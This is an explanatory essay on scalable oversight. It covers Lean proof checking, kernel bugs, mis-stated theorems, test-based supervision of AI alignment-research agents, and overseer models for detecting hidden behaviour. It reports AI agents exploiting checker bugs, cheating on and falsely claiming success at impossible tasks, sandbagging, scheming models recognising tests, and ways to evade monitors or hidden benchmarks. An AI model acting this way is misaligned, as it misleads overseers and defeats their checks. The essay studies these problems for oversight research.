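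OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, released on 24 November 2026, shows how much harder it can be to find a proof than to check it. A polytope is a shape with flat sides, like a cube, in any number of dimensions. Getting from one corner of a cube to the opposite corner along the edges takes three steps. The conjecture was that the number of steps needed between any two corners of any polytope is at most a fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and sides. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls trying to settle the question in 2010 with an open online collaboration of mathematicians. The AI's proof constructs polytopes for which the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial.

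Nobody could confirm the solution to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by tracing paths on the polytopes, because the smallest one in the proof has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, according to an AI that the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts consulted. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts admits not having looked at the proof but believes the result because it came with a Lean certificate.

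This confidence doesn't depend on how the prover's ability compares with anyone else's. If the kernel is correct, then

for every statement S and every proposed proof p, if the kernel accepts p as a proof of S, S follows from Lean's axioms.

A more capable prover can prove more true statements, but a sound proof checker accepts no proof of a false one, even from a superintelligence. Human approval doesn't give this protection, because raters accept some bad programs.

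The overseer still needs enough computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, describes checking Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program and may have bugs. A bug can make it accept a "proof" of a false statement, and a more capable prover is more likely to find such a bug. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers, that exploited a kernel bug and that an independent checker also accepted.

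Lean's creator de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents have become very effective at finding such bugs. Lean's developers responded by adding four more checkers, so that users can run a proof through all of them. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction unless the underlying set theory contains one. Claude wrote both the checker and that proof under close human supervision. Since the software that runs con-leche could also have a bug, the developers made a version in a different programming language and proved that it follows the same checking procedure. An error would then go unnoticed only if it affected both languages in the same way.

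Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) recounts how mathematicians turned to con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner, who supervised con-leche's development, has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, and recommends stricter checks for them than for ordinary work.

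A stronger prover therefore makes checker bugs more dangerous, but developers can guard against them more easily than against the errors of human judges. The checker is small and changes slowly, so people and AI systems can examine it for years before relying on it, and any bug they fix stays fixed.

### Does the theorem mean what people think it means?

A correct checker guarantees that the formal statement is true, but someone still has to confirm that it is the statement they wanted. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then

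aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, however, the natural numbers include 0. Setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. An AI could disprove it at once, and the kernel would correctly accept the disproof, even though Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

Anyone who knows Lean and some mathematics could spot this mistake without being able to prove the theorem. Formal proof requires at least this much competence from an overseer, and for a short statement the requirement stays the same however capable the prover becomes.

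But some theorem statements depend on many definitions. Xena discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, produced by an AI system from the company Axiom. The definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it, since a badly wrong version would probably have been false and so impossible to prove. That is reasonable evidence against honest mistakes, but an agent that wanted to mislead people could choose a wrong statement that it knew how to prove. So the gap in ability between agent and overseer matters again when the agent writes the definitions as well as the proof.

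Overseers can also skip this step because there is too much to read. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena later found that in about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In one case, the code proved a corollary instead. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might have missed the difference.

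The same problem arises when people use proofs to check software. Suppose a developer asks an agent to prove that its "/safedir" program is secure, and defines "secure" as opening only files whose path begins with "/safedir/". The final slash rules out "/safedir-private", the directory that fooled the raters. But "/safedir/../private" also begins with "/safedir/", and it leads outside the directory because the two dots mean "go up one level". So the agent can give a valid proof that an insecure program meets the definition. Formal proof would help even less with an agent that is supposed to act as people want, since nobody knows how to state that formally.

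### Is checking usually easier than producing?

Reward modelling rests on the premise that judging work is easier than doing it. Christiano has argued that this is true in almost every field of research. The disproof of the Hirsch conjecture supports his view, since mathematicians had tried for years to settle the question and a computer could check the proof that finally did. Outside mathematics, a doctor who could never have invented a vaccine can tell from a well-run trial that it prevents a disease.

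John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objects that people get this intuition from a biased set of problems. They think of tasks like solving equations, which belong to the class NP, where answers are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, so no method can check every possible answer to this task.

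Something similar happens when the overseer needs to know that a flaw is absent, as in Arbital's example of the original story. A customer who wants to be sure that a chip has no back door has to consider every place where one could be, even though the engineer only had to not add one.

The overseer can sometimes avoid the problem by asking for a different kind of answer. For example, a customer might accept a program only if it comes with a proof that it stops. This gives the producer more work but makes checking easy. Lean normally requires a proof of this kind before it accepts a function that calls itself. However, the customer has to reject some programs that do stop, because nobody can find the proof.

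How much Christiano's view helps a weak overseer therefore depends on which valuable tasks let the agent supply everything needed to check its work. On those tasks, the agent's greater ability is mostly an advantage. For long informal arguments, debate is meant to provide something similar by having an equally capable opponent point out any flaws. When neither approach is possible, the overseer has to search for mistakes that the agent may be better at hiding.

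### Goals that people can measure but not prove

Many useful goals have no formal definition but do have tests. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used such tests to supervise AI agents doing alignment research. The study's training methods reduced ten kinds of alignment failure, including obeying instructions hidden in a document, revealing private information and answering confidently when unsure.

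For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, and then had about 30 minutes on one processor to train a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. A separate system tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results and try again.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, much like the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would average 60% but have a geometric mean of 0.

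The researchers took several precautions against cheating. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know about one other benchmark, which the operating system blocked them from accessing. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read their code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The system also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

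For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method improved the result on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, which suggests they had learned to do well on that test without fixing the underlying behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. For three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero while also preserving the model's abilities. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them.

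Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between people and AI is unfair. The people couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them, while each team of agents had about 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores will also make a method look better than it is. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour in computing, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

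The people who chose the benchmarks didn't need to be able to invent the winning methods, so this kind of oversight can work with a weaker overseer. But the tests have to capture the failure well enough that an agent can't improve the scores without fixing the failure. The agents must also be unable to break into the hidden data or get forbidden code past the monitor, which was only as capable as they were and may have shared their blind spots.

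### When people's judgement is systematically wrong

Chen and colleagues chose this task partly because Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can supervise most alignment research in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts agree on what counts as a correct answer, from "fuzzy" tasks, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to write a rule for doing so. The danger comes from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, despite the lack of evidence for it.

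Deciding whether a new AI system is safe to release involves several such tasks. Developers can't put the system in a position to cause a disaster and see whether it does, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They have to judge how much they can infer from this evidence about the real system, and to combine many pieces of it that may share a weakness.

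Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals. An honest model always passes each test, and a scheming one passes a third of the time. After one pass, the chance that the model is scheming falls to 25%. After five passes on independent tests, it falls to about 0.4%. But if a scheming model that recognises one test recognises all five, the last four tests add nothing and the chance stays at 25%. A developer who treats these tests as independent will then underestimate the risk by a factor of about 60, even though every test result is correct.

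Human researchers make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons to expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to catch:

- Training for human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't make and so may not look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and thereby tell the model under examination that it is being tested.
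- Solutions for very capable systems may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all.
- Agents often have the same weights, data and training, so many of them may make the same mistake.

Only the third reason depends on the agent being smarter than its reviewers. A less capable agent can still make strange mistakes, or repeat one mistake in every study it contributes to, so keeping the overseer smarter than the agent would not fully solve the problem. The other reasons may also become more serious as agents improve and produce more research than anyone can read.

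Agents already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible programming problems, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. The testers could recognise these failures because they knew the problems had no solution, but nobody has that knowledge in open-ended research.

The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues show that agents can make progress on failures that people already know how to measure, and they limit their conclusion to those failures. Bowkis and colleagues think agents can do this kind of work in the early stages of automation, while people judge what the results mean. They are concerned about the later stage, when agents choose the measurements and write the safety assessments. They see two possible approaches: training agents on easier tasks and predicting how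 they will behave on harder ones, or using scalable oversight to improve the feedback. But they doubt that methods such as debate can yet handle evidence with correlated errors.

### Overseers that specialise in one agent

An overseer that is less capable in general might compensate by knowing a great deal about one particular agent. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, plans to build such an AI overseer. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training a model on a very large number of experiments on one "subject model". The experiments might change the subject's instructions, retrain it on new data or alter its internal activations, then record what it does. After further practice on oversight tasks with checkable answers, the overseer would learn to answer people's questions about the subject in ordinary language.

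Each experiment is a short computer program. For example, a program might test when the subject is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse than it can. The program generates 20 tasks of a given kind and gives each one to the subject twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once unlabelled. Another AI model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10. If the unlabelled replies score more than 1.5 points higher on average, the program records that the subject may be sandbagging. The overseer predicts which kinds of task will produce this result, and people can run the program to check the prediction.

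A weaker overseer could keep up with the subject because it can give the subject the same task a thousand times, change one detail and compare the results, while the subject may see each task only once. The training data also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the subject. The correct answer is whatever the program outputs, so Steinhardt argues that the data can never be "wrong".

The plan assumes that any well-defined oversight question can be turned into a prediction about the output of such programs, which Steinhardt calls the oversight-as-inference hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is true, somebody has to choose the right program, just as somebody has to choose the right theorem in Lean. In the sandbagging example, a subject that treats every prompt as a possible evaluation might do equally badly with and without the label, so the program would show no difference. The subject might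 also write shorter replies when the label is present, and the rating model could wrongly rate them as less skilled because they are short. The rating model also has to be good enough to recognise skilled work, which becomes harder as the subject improves.

Steinhardt checks the hypothesis by writing several oversight questions in this form, which shows that people can often express what they want to know as an experiment. In July 2026, the overseer was still a plan, with a series of small versions to be built first. The important test will be whether it can find hidden behaviour in a more capable subject when its designers don't already know what to look for.
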